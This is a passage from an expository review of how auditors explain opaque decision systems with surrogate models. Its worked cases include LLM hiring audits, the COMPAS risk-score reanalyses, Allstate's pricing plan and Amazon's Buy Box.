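Suppose a company's screening model gives every job applicant 2 points, adds 3 for at least five years of experience, and adds 4 more if an experienced applicant also has the required skill. It ignores where people live. Among the applicants in the company's records, half are experienced and half have the skill, independently. But 90% of the experienced applicants live in the capital, compared with 10% of the rest, so people in the capital score 4 points higher on average. If the records leave out experience, a surrogate trained on them will use residence instead and give residence a high importance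 score.

Now suppose the auditor writes several hundred fictitious applications and sets each attribute by a coin toss. Residence is no longer correlated with experience, so the average scores for the capital and elsewhere will be about the same. An attribute assigned at random cannot be a proxy for anything else in the application, including things the auditor never thought to record.

With data like these, a simple linear regression already gives the average effects: 5 points for experience, 2 for the skill and none for residence. Its R² is 0.88, yet it gets every score wrong by a point:

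| Experience | Skill | Model's score | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 8 |

The skill adds 4 points for experienced applicants and nothing for the others, which is an interaction. A tree with two splits reproduces all four scores. Trees also find thresholds. If the auditor varied experience from 0 to 10 years, a tree would locate the jump at five years, whereas the regression would fit a sloping line through it. A researcher can add interactions and steps to a regression but has to think of them first, and ten attributes have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples.

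Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage in *ProxySPEX*, using language models and a model that matches images with text. As in ProxySHAP, they hid random parts of each input and trained boosted trees on the resulting outputs. The trees reproduced the outputs roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully than linear regression and kept improving with more queries after the regression had stopped. They also did better than random forests, which are poor at learning the sum of several separate interactions. Boosting may therefore be the better choice for data from a random design. However, the method takes many queries, between 4,096 and 16,384 for a single 256-word film review.

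### Inventing cases where the tree needs them

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the cases again. With 303 heart patients, a tree that is four splits deep has about 19 patients in each group, too few to choose the next split well. TREPAN solves this problem by asking the network for more. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the procedure:

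1. Label the training cases with the network's outputs.
2. Find the group where another split could raise fidelity most. This is the group with the highest product of two numbers: the share of all cases that reach it, and the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Invent cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that group, drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data. Have the network label them, until there are at least 1,000 cases to choose the split from.
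4. Make the best split and return to step 2. Stop when the tree has 15 splits or every group is almost uniform.

On four datasets, the trees made the same predictions as the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They also predicted the true outcomes better than ordinary trees trained on those outcomes. For heart disease, their accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary tree and 84.5% for the network.

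TREPAN draws every feature separately, so its invented patients can be as unrealistic as the ones that shuffling creates. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by modeling the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own averages and spreads, and drawing each new case from one cluster. Features that differ between clusters therefore stay linked, although they vary independently within a cluster.

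Like TREPAN, the algorithm draws cases directly from the part of the distribution that each split applies to. An older method, born-again trees, draws cases from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside that part, which leaves few for the deeper splits. Bastani and his colleagues used each method to extract ten trees from the same black box. With 20,000 samples, 67% of the splits matched between pairs of their trees, compared with 25% for the born-again trees. Their trees also had higher fidelity than CART trees in all 12 further comparisons, though often by a small margin.

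#### What the extracted trees revealed

The black box in their main experiment was a random forest that used 384 features from diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic data to classify patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol had a low predicted risk if they also had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that people who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year and may have received advice on lowering their risk. The data fit this explanation, since among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a higher diabetes risk than those with one.

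A hospital that used this model to target prevention might have withheld help from patients who needed it. The rule applied only to one subgroup, so none of the diagnoses in this part of the tree ranked in the top 40 on the forest's own importance scores, which measured relative influence, a form of impurity importance. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk overall but −0.098 in the subgroup. The rule would probably not have shown up in a surrogate forest's ranking either.

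The other main experiment used a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The extracted tree showed that the controller's choice depended on the cart's position, although the best push should not. Bastani and his colleagues think this happened because every training run started from a similar position, so position and velocity were closely correlated and the controller could use either. The controller itself relied on the proxy, as the surrogate did. The researchers checked the tree's answers to questions about such symmetries against the controller, and all of the answers matched. The controller might therefore fail if the cart started somewhere else.

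### When the invented cases are unrealistic

Making features independent also changes which cases are common. In the screening example, experienced applicants outside the capital and inexperienced ones inside it make up 10% of real applicants but 50% of the coin-toss applications. If the model behaved oddly only in those cases, many of the surrogate's splits would describe behavior that few real applicants encounter. Its fidelity and importance scores would be averages over the invented applications, so they would not describe the real applicant population.

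*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) introduces TREPAC, a successor to TREPAN that calculates how many labeled cases it needs to keep the tree's error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. This guarantee of fidelity is again limited to cases drawn from the distribution that generated the queries.

A sensible compromise is to train the surrogate on invented cases, which vary the features independently, and then measure its fidelity and feature importances on realistic ones. The auditor can also leave out impossible combinations of features. But rare cases can still matter. Someone may move a cart's starting point, which would make unfamiliar positions common, and an inexperienced applicant from the capital is entitled to a fair score even if few such people apply.

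### Switching training data on and off

Researchers can use a random design to vary a model's training data instead of its inputs. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, did this to work out how much each contributor of images affects an image generator. A contributor might be an artist, a brand or a hospital. Their method is as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the contributors.
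2. Estimate how a model trained only on their images would perform, using a measure such as image quality.
3. Repeat this for several hundred subsets.
4. Train boosted trees to predict the measure from which contributors were switched on.
5. Calculate the trees' SHAP values with interventional TreeSHAP, using the empty subset as the background.

Retraining the generator for every subset would take too long, since each retraining and measurement took 234 minutes even on the smallest task. Lu and colleagues instead keep the full model and generate images only from the chosen contributors' prompts, which took 11 minutes. This assumes that the model would generate much the same images for one artist's prompts if it had not been trained on the other artists' work.

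They tested the trees and the shortcut separately. For the trees, they created artificial problems with ten contributors, for which they could calculate the exact SHAP values. With 512 subsets, the trees' error was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP, a standard method based on linear regression. KernelSHAP did well when the contributions just added up, so the trees' advantage again came from interactions. But 512 is half of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten contributors, while one of the real tasks had 258 artists and used 700 subsets, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

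The shortcut's accuracy varied by task. On the smallest task, its typical error was 7% of the measure's range, close to the 5% difference between retrainings with different random seeds. On a set of fashion photographs, its typical error was 27%, while retrainings differed by 12%.

Lu and colleagues also applied the method to a generator of skin images trained on data from ten hospitals. In its images, signs of melanoma were correlated with signs of the patient's sex (r = 0.21). SurrogateSHAP attributed this mostly to one hospital, whose images often contained hair. The researchers tested this attribution more directly than most studies of surrogates do, by removing that hospital's data and retraining the model. The correlation almost disappeared.

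These scores show whose data made the model behave as it does, not which inputs it responds to in a particular case. At a bank, the method could show which branch's past decisions had made the system harsher, but not whether the system uses income.

### Language models as recruiters and officials

Random designs suit language models because a researcher can write thousands of fictitious applications and have the model judge them all. Social scientists have long done this with human recruiters on a smaller scale. The next two studies estimate the effects of the randomized inputs with regressions rather than a forest's importance scores.

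*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) studied a model used by Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The researchers combined attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate and first name into 10,800 profiles of software developers, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged three ratings per pair because two single answers can differ by chance, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. The table shows how the rating changed when a candidate differed from a well-matched man with a European name and a master's degree.

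| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Only distantly related skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | About 0 |

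The regression had an R² of 0.90. A random forest trained on the same data reached 0.93, and even this small gain may be exaggerated because the researchers measured it on the training data. The regression captured the penalty for both high and low rates only because the researchers treated each rate as a separate category. A straight line would have missed most of this penalty.

The model also weighed some attributes differently for different groups, which the average effects don't show. For men with Arabic names, the penalty for having no platform history was 0.068 points larger, and the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller. These differences are tiny on a ten-point scale, but a ranking of attributes that put first names last would not have shown them.

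The ranking also depends on the values the researchers chose. Inexperienced candidates had one year of experience for a project that asked for five. If they had been given four years, the penalty might have been much smaller and experience might have ranked lower.

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as American immigration officers. Each model chose 10,000 times between two applicants whose nine attributes varied at random. They analyzed the choices with a logit model, in which each attribute multiplies the odds of admission by a fixed factor. Compared with planning to look for work after arrival, having a contract with an American employer multiplied the odds by about 11 for GPT-3.5 and 81 for GPT-4. The factor was 1.8 for people in an earlier experiment with the same attributes. People probably answer less consistently, which shrinks all their factors,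 so it is safer to compare how the attributes rank than how large their factors are. Employment plans ranked first for both models and for people.

Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models, and the answers did not always match the choices. An auditor who relied on those answers would have misjudged the effects of both gender and nationality. GPT-3.5 said that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but both models favored women. GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq might need extra security checks, yet it was more likely to admit them than otherwise identical applicants from India.

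Mao and Zhao estimated only the average effect of each attribute. In the interviews, GPT-3.5 wrote that earlier trips to the United States might count against people fleeing persecution, because they could have sought asylum before. This would be an interaction between attributes, which Mao and Zhao did not test for. They warn that adding many interactions to their model could lead to overfitting. A tree ensemble trained on the 10,000 choices and checked on separate ones would be a natural way to look for interactions. However, some of the cases were improbable, such as the German construction worker escaping persecution in one of the example prompts.

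### How the form of the question changes the answer

A recruiter can ask a language model to rate candidates one at a time, accept or reject them, or rank them side by side. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank groups of three, skills became by far the most influential attribute. Names and education gained weight, while experience and platform history lost weight. The researchers reported each attribute's share of the total weight, so the share for names could have risen partly because the shares for experience and platform history fell. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

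Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the effect of the format on a larger scale. A benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants in ratings but penalized some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five recent models applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically clear difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the aid study, but the lending and triage data were not precise enough to do the same.

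Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. Both effects are small, and the data are not enough to tell which is larger. The study therefore supports the claim that list position affects rank, but not the general claim that rating and ranking produce different biases.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found two ways a random design can fail. When they showed models one application under four different names, the models always ranked all four equally, so the comparison could not reveal a preference. When asked later, the models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers had to vary the quality of the applications as well to make the test less obvious.

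The other failure was in the researchers' own test of reworded instructions, where Black applicants seemed to receive ratings 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants. The procedure for assigning names had accidentally given the Black applicants weaker applications, and the gap disappeared once the researchers balanced the assignment. Before training a surrogate, an auditor should therefore check that the attributes are independent in the finished data.

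In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that the format mattered more when they varied qualifications instead of names. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding or removing up to three qualifications at a time, and had four language models give judgments in six formats. Scores from 0 to 100 changed more often than five-point ratings, and yes-or-no decisions changed least often. The required qualifications had measurably different effects in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model when the models gave scores, but in only 15 when they gave yes-or-no decisions.

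Comparisons between candidates depended heavily on order. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Vohra and Ravikiran had found an advantage for the first position, so an auditor cannot correct for order with a fixed adjustment. A better approach is to randomize the order and include position among the surrogate's features, so that the auditor can compare its importance with that of the qualifications.

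The format of the model's answers can determine whether a surrogate detects a qualification. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But the model shortlisted every version every time. A forest trained on its yes-or-no answers for this job would give all of the qualifications an importance of zero, while one trained on the scores would not. Both forests would be correct, because removing the qualifications lowered the applicant's score but didn't keep the applicant off the shortlist.

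An importance ranking from one prompt format therefore supports only the claim that these attributes changed this model's answers to this question, over the values and combinations the auditor tried. To make a claim about an employer's screening system, the auditor needs to use the employer's prompt and output format. If these are secret, the auditor can repeat the experiment in several formats and report only the parts of the ranking that hold in all of them.

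## Audits of risk scores and insurance prices from released records

Auditors who cannot query a system have to rely on records of its past decisions. In the most disputed case, COMPAS, the public records lack most of the system's inputs.

### ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores

Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation behind its COMPAS scores secret. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

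COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels scores above 4 as medium or high risk. ProPublica's journalists fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict who scored above 4. The regression was a surrogate because it predicted the score rather than reoffending, though it was not a tree ensemble. Its features were race, sex, age group, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Reoffending happened after the score was given, so it cannot have influenced the score, but ProPublica included it to adjust for differences in reoffending between groups.

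The journalists concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. This figure is for men aged 25 to 45 who face a felony charge, have no prior offenses and do not reoffend. For a white man in this group, the regression gives log-odds of −1.526, or a 17.9% chance of a higher score. Being Black adds 0.477 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 25.9%, 1.45 times as high. For otherwise identical men under 25, the chance rises from 44.6% to 56.4%, 1.27 times as high.

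Race is not one of the 137 questions on the COMPAS questionnaire, as ProPublica reported, so the result does not mean the formula contains race. The system might use a variable that is correlated with race and missing from the regression. The regression might also misrepresent how its other inputs affect the score, and the race term might compensate for the error. Later researchers investigated both possibilities.

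ProPublica's best-known finding compares scores directly with outcomes. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. This finding does not depend on a surrogate, so the problems with the regression do not affect it.

### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for auditors who have a system's scores and the true outcomes but no query access:

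1. Check whether the log-odds of the outcome rise in a straight line with the score. If they do not, rescale the score until they do.
2. Train a surrogate on the scores.
3. Train a second model of the same type on the true outcomes, using the same cases and features.
4. For each feature, subtract the second model's effect from the surrogate's, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
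5. Test whether the data lack important inputs.

Each model's prediction is a sum of separate effects:

$$\text{prediction}=c+\sum_{j}s_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}s_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here c is a constant, s_j is a curve for feature j, and s_jk is a joint term for features j and k. The outcome model predicts log-odds because its outcomes are yes or no. An ensemble of short boosted trees produces each curve, as in the explainable boosting machines that Liu and Yang audited. Researchers can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's, but Tan and colleagues see no obvious way to compare two random forests.

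If the surrogate's curve for prior offenses rises more steeply than the outcome model's, the score seems to penalize prior offenses more than reoffending rates justify. Using the same data for both models rules out some other explanations, but not omitted inputs. If the records don't include employment, the curves for other features will absorb part of its effect in both models. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels this out only if the system gives employment the same weight it has in predicting reoffending.

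#### Two systems with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on systems they could check. One was a formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in their clothing. Trained on 126,457 stops with 40 features, the surrogate recovered all three weights and gave the other features zero weight.

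The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they contained information about shootings that the score did not use. This is good evidence that a surrogate trained on records can distinguish the features a score uses from those it doesn't. But in both tests the records appear to have contained all the important inputs, which is rarely true of records from a secret system.

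#### Fidelity and omitted inputs

The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of three kinds of surrogate, in points on each score's own scale.

| Score | Scale | Linear model | Additive tree model | Random forest | Evidence of omitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Lending Club loan rating | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.48 | No |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 14.0 | Little |
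| New York weapon formula | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | No |

An error of 2 points is large on COMPAS's ten-point scale. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing the average every time would give an error of 2.87, so the additive model's R² would be only about 0.51. The forest did no better, which suggests that the type of model was not the problem. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to just 2.1.

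The test in step 5 supports the remaining explanation, that the records lack important inputs. Suppose COMPAS adds points for drug problems, which also make reoffending more likely, but the records do not mention drugs. Both models will tend to be wrong about the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the two models' errors are correlated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while the correlations for the other three systems were zero or very close to it.

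A correlation near zero does not prove that the records are complete. If a system penalized people for something unrecorded that had no bearing on reoffending, the surrogate would make errors but the outcome model would not, so their errors would not be correlated. An auditor would especially want to know about such an input. The test also misses an omitted input that the recorded features can reconstruct, because neither model then makes errors.

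#### What the comparison found

For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on the effect of prior offenses. But the surrogate gave Black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes justified. It also gave women a higher risk than the outcome model did. The surrogate gave people aged 18 and 19 a low risk, although the outcome model gave the youngest people the highest risk.

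Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for such gaps but do not claim to know which is right. Only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, so the models had few cases to learn from. COMPAS may be too simple to capture how youth interacts with other factors, or it may use inputs missing from the records. Because their own test suggested that the records lack some inputs COMPAS uses, the race difference is weak evidence about how COMPAS works.

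The Lending Club result is based on better data. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than in later years. In the surrogate, this effect changed much less. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its ratings slowly as conditions changed. They could see this difference only because they included the year as a feature.

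### Subtracting the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object to every attempt to explain COMPAS by fitting a model to ProPublica's features, including Tan and colleagues' attempt. If age is correlated with questionnaire answers missing from that data, the fitted curve for age will include part of those answers' effect. Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age while avoiding this problem.

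They started from the company's guide for practitioners, which gives this formula for the violence score:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{score}={}&-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{history of violence}\\&+w_4\,\text{vocation and education}+w_5\,\text{history of noncompliance}\end{aligned}$$

The guide does not give the weights. The last three terms are subscales, each calculated from several questionnaire answers. Rudin and colleagues had the following inputs, after adding probation records to ProPublica's data:

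| Subscale | Inputs available | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence score |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

They reasoned that the lowest score at any age should belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has the least risky answer to every other question. Only age would then contribute to that person's score. In a plot of everyone's raw score (the number behind the 1-to-10 score) against age, the lower edge of the points should therefore show the effect of age alone. People with other risk factors lie above the edge and do not affect it, even if those factors are correlated with age.

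The edge was steep for young people and flatter for older ones, although by the company's formula it should have been a straight line. For the general score, each extra year of age lowered the score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, 0.033 up to about 50, and 0.021 after that. The violence score fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 after about 48.

This method assumes that the effects of the inputs add up, that only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, and that people with the least risky answers exist at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check the last assumption against criminal records, but the answers on work, education and drugs were missing. They also fitted each curve to only about 100 people. Still, the edge is highest at the youngest ages, which casts doubt on the low risk that Tan and colleagues' surrogate gave to 18- and 19-year-olds.

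#### Predicting the rest with and without race

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each raw score and trained several models to predict the remainder. Each model used the recorded criminal history and both ages, first without race and then with it. The table gives the typical errors in raw-score points.

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
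|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

The drop-column importance of race is small, since including race lowered the error by only 1.7% to 3.2%. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. This agrees with the range Fisher and colleagues found, in which some good models of COMPAS did not rely on race or sex at all.

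However, a small change in error can hide a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by δ points and that the other features cannot predict who belongs to which group. Adding group membership to the model then reduces the squared error by δ²/4. For the boosted trees and the general score, this gives

$$\delta = 2\sqrt{0.521^2-0.506^2}\approx 0.25$$

The random forest gives a gap of about 0.20. These figures are rough, but for a defendant under 33, a gap of that size equals the effect of being about four years younger. The table therefore shows that a model can predict COMPAS almost as well without race, but not that Black and white defendants with the same age and record get the same score. The gap could come from an input the models omit, such as employment, even if COMPAS does not use race.

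#### The case against ProPublica's inference

Rudin and colleagues make two arguments against ProPublica's regression. First, an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, since models without race were almost as accurate. Second, ProPublica divided defendants into three age groups and treated everyone within a group as the same age, but the general score falls by nearly 0.9 points between the ages of 25 and 45 on the reconstructed curve. If Black defendants are younger on average than white defendants in the same group, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

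Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint gives a median age of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. It wrongly describes ProPublica's regression as assuming a straight-line effect of age, and the published version corrects this. The criticism still applies to the three broad age groups that the regression uses, but it does not show how much of the 45% figure comes from age.

The age difference also matters for ProPublica's finding about error rates. In the preprint, a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10% more often than white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was larger, and Rudin and colleagues suggest that age and other features that differ between the groups might explain it.

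### The replies and what remains disputed

Northpointe had already called the regression misspecified in 2016. ProPublica replied that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores after adjusting for other factors, not trying to predict reoffending. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016) also concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

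Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza also replied to the 2020 paper. They called the formula in the guide an informal description and wrote that how the company transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), taking this as a sign that the effect of age may be curved, as they had inferred.

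Another objection exposed a weakness in the reanalysis. Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without age as a feature to check that they had removed the whole effect of age, and found almost no difference. But Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that both sets of models included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

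Jackson and Mendoza also explained that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges in their reanalysis. One arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues had found that criminal history had surprisingly little effect on the scores. When they switched to arrests, the lower edge of the general score plotted against criminal history became clearer, and they now think that better data might reveal how the two are related. An auditor can therefore underestimate an input's importance by recording it in a different form from the one the system receives.

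In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant also disputed the claim that its risk model has 137 inputs, saying that most of the questions assess people's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 inputs. This weakens Rudin's earlier calculation that a 1% rate of typing errors would affect more than half of questionnaires. With 26 inputs and the same error rate, about 23% of violence scores would have at least one wrong input.

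In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova disputes the broader argument that transparency should come before other kinds of fairness. She writes that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model. Rudin and colleagues reply that a public formula would often make such bias much easier to find, and they doubt that ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history.

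The central question is still open because nobody outside the company has the missing answers. The public records contain 4 of the 26 subscale inputs for the general score and 11 of the 26 for the violence score, and none on work, education or drugs. ProPublica reported that Northpointe had confirmed using education and employment. If these inputs are correlated with race, COMPAS could give Black defendants higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record without using race. Rudin and colleagues would not count this as dependence on race itself, but it could still be bias for Tan and colleagues, who argue that a model can be racially biased even when race is not an input. With the missing answers, researchers could measure how much of any gap these inputs explain, but people would still disagree about whether a court should use them.

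### Allstate's price increases

An audit of car insurance prices had much more complete records. In 2020 The Markup, a news organization, analyzed a pricing plan that the insurer Allstate had submitted to Maryland's regulators in 2013. For each of 92,792 policyholders, the filing gave the current price, the price that Allstate's new risk model recommended, and the price Allstate proposed to charge while moving customers to the new model. It also listed the sex and birthdate of the oldest driver, the area, and the number of years with a previous insurer.

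Allstate proposed to adjust each customer's price by a personal factor rather than move everyone to the recommended price at once. The factor was based partly on "retention models," which predict how likely a customer is to leave after a price change. The table of factors was 1,101 pages long.

The Markup's reporters first fitted a linear regression to predict the proposed prices from the current and recommended prices. It had an R² of 0.994 but predicted poorly for a small group of customers, all of whom faced increases of more than 9.5%. The reporters therefore divided the 92,722 policyholders they could match to census data into three categories: 48,700 with a decrease or no change, 42,191 with a small increase, and 1,831 with a large one.

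They then trained a decision tree, at most three splits deep, on 80% of the records to predict the category. Its features were the current price, the gap between the current and recommended prices, and the personal details in the filing. They also tested the income and racial makeup of the customer's area. The tree was right on 99.69% of the remaining records.

That figure is weak evidence of how well the tree predicts large increases, because only 2% of customers received one. A tree that classified every large increase as small but sorted everyone else equally well would still have been right about 97.8% of the time. It is better evidence that the tree found 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data and wrongly predicted one for only 7 other customers.

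The analysis revealed a simple pattern:

- Customers whose recommended price was lower than their current one got a discount of at most 0.5%. One was paying $6,149.75 for six months when the recommended price was $1,795.52, and would have saved $5.83.
- Customers due an increase generally had it capped at about 5%.
- Customers due an increase of at least $381 who already paid more than $1,883.97 faced increases of up to 20%.

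The Markup compares two 32-year-old men in the same county, each due an increase of about 22%. The man paying $814.48 would have faced an increase of 4.8%, and the man paying $2,617.42 would have faced an increase of 20%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the current price, because 22% of the lower price is about $178, so the man paying it also failed the $381 condition.

The cut-offs were not exact. Another 200 customers met both conditions for a large increase, but their increases were capped at about 5%. Most of them were paying within $100 of the cut-off. The retention models had dozens of inputs, and the many that are missing from the records may explain the exceptions.

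Men, people aged 41 to 62, and people in areas where more than 75% of residents were not white were overrepresented among customers with large increases. This does not show that Allstate's system used sex, age or race to choose those customers, though the disparity would have affected customers either way. The two price conditions reproduce the categories almost perfectly without that information, and The Markup links the age pattern to the higher prices that middle-aged customers already paid.

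A single tree was enough because the plan treated customers differently on either side of a few cut-offs, which a tree can represent. The records also contained the prices that determined the category, so the tree did not have to rely on proxies. Allstate's own documents list the current price among the retention models' inputs, whereas most of the COMPAS inputs could not be confirmed this way. The reporters' task was also simpler than a full surrogate's, because their tree predicts which of three categories a customer falls into, not whether an increase will be 10% or 20%. A forest might have predicted the exact prices better, but the two conditions would have been harder to read from its importance scores.

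Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics. It called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan never took effect. Maryland had rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory. The Markup found that Allstate was using retention models in at least 10 other states. The company creates a different version for each state, so the cut-offs found in Maryland may not apply elsewhere.

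## Audits of Amazon's seller and search rankings

Anyone can see on Amazon's website which seller will fill an order and which product comes first in a search, but not how Amazon made either choice. Researchers can scrape thousands of these decisions, along with the prices, ratings and labels shown beside them. Two audits trained random forests on this kind of data. As with COMPAS, the data lacked some inputs that the system probably uses, such as how often customers return a product.

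### Which seller wins the Buy Box

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon itself may be one of them. An algorithm picks one offer as the default, and a customer who clicks "Add to Cart" buys from that seller. The panel with this button is called the Buy Box. The other offers appear on a separate page, which few customers use.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, tracked 1,000 best-selling products for six weeks in 2015. Every 25 minutes they saved each product's page and the first two pages of offers, which usually listed the 20 cheapest sellers. They then trained a random forest to predict whether a seller would win the Buy Box. The table gives the impurity importance of the forest's seven features.

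| Feature | Importance |
|---|---|
| Difference from the lowest price | 0.36 |
| Ratio to the lowest price | 0.33 |
| Share of positive feedback | 0.10 |
| Is Amazon the seller? | 0.10 |
| Amount of feedback | 0.06 |
| Average rating | 0.03 |
| Does Amazon store and ship the product? | 0.02 |

For products with many sellers, the forest predicted the winner correctly 75% to 85% of the time. Always choosing the cheapest offer and always choosing the offer at the top of Amazon's own list were each right only 50% to 60% of the time. The algorithm must therefore use more than price.

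The forest's lead may be smaller than it looks, because the data contain repeated snapshots of the same products. For 31% of products, the same seller held the Buy Box for all six weeks. If the researchers split the snapshots at random into training and test sets, many test cases would have had near-copies in the training set. A seller's exact amount of feedback almost identifies the seller, so the forest could have memorized who usually wins. Keeping all of a product's snapshots in the same set would reduce this problem.

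#### Two versions of price

The two price features measure almost the same thing. The cheapest seller always has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, and both numbers rise with price. The gap between the features' scores, 0.36 and 0.33, therefore means little, and treating price as one feature with a combined score of 0.69 makes more sense.

Even the combined score may be too high, because including two price features gives price more chances to appear in the trees. If each split chooses between two features drawn at random from the seven, at least one price feature is available at 52% of splits. With only one price feature, and so six features in total, that share would be 33%. Removing both price features and retraining the forest would have measured the importance of price better. But the cheapest offer wins more than half the time even when there are many sellers, which is separate evidence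 that price matters.

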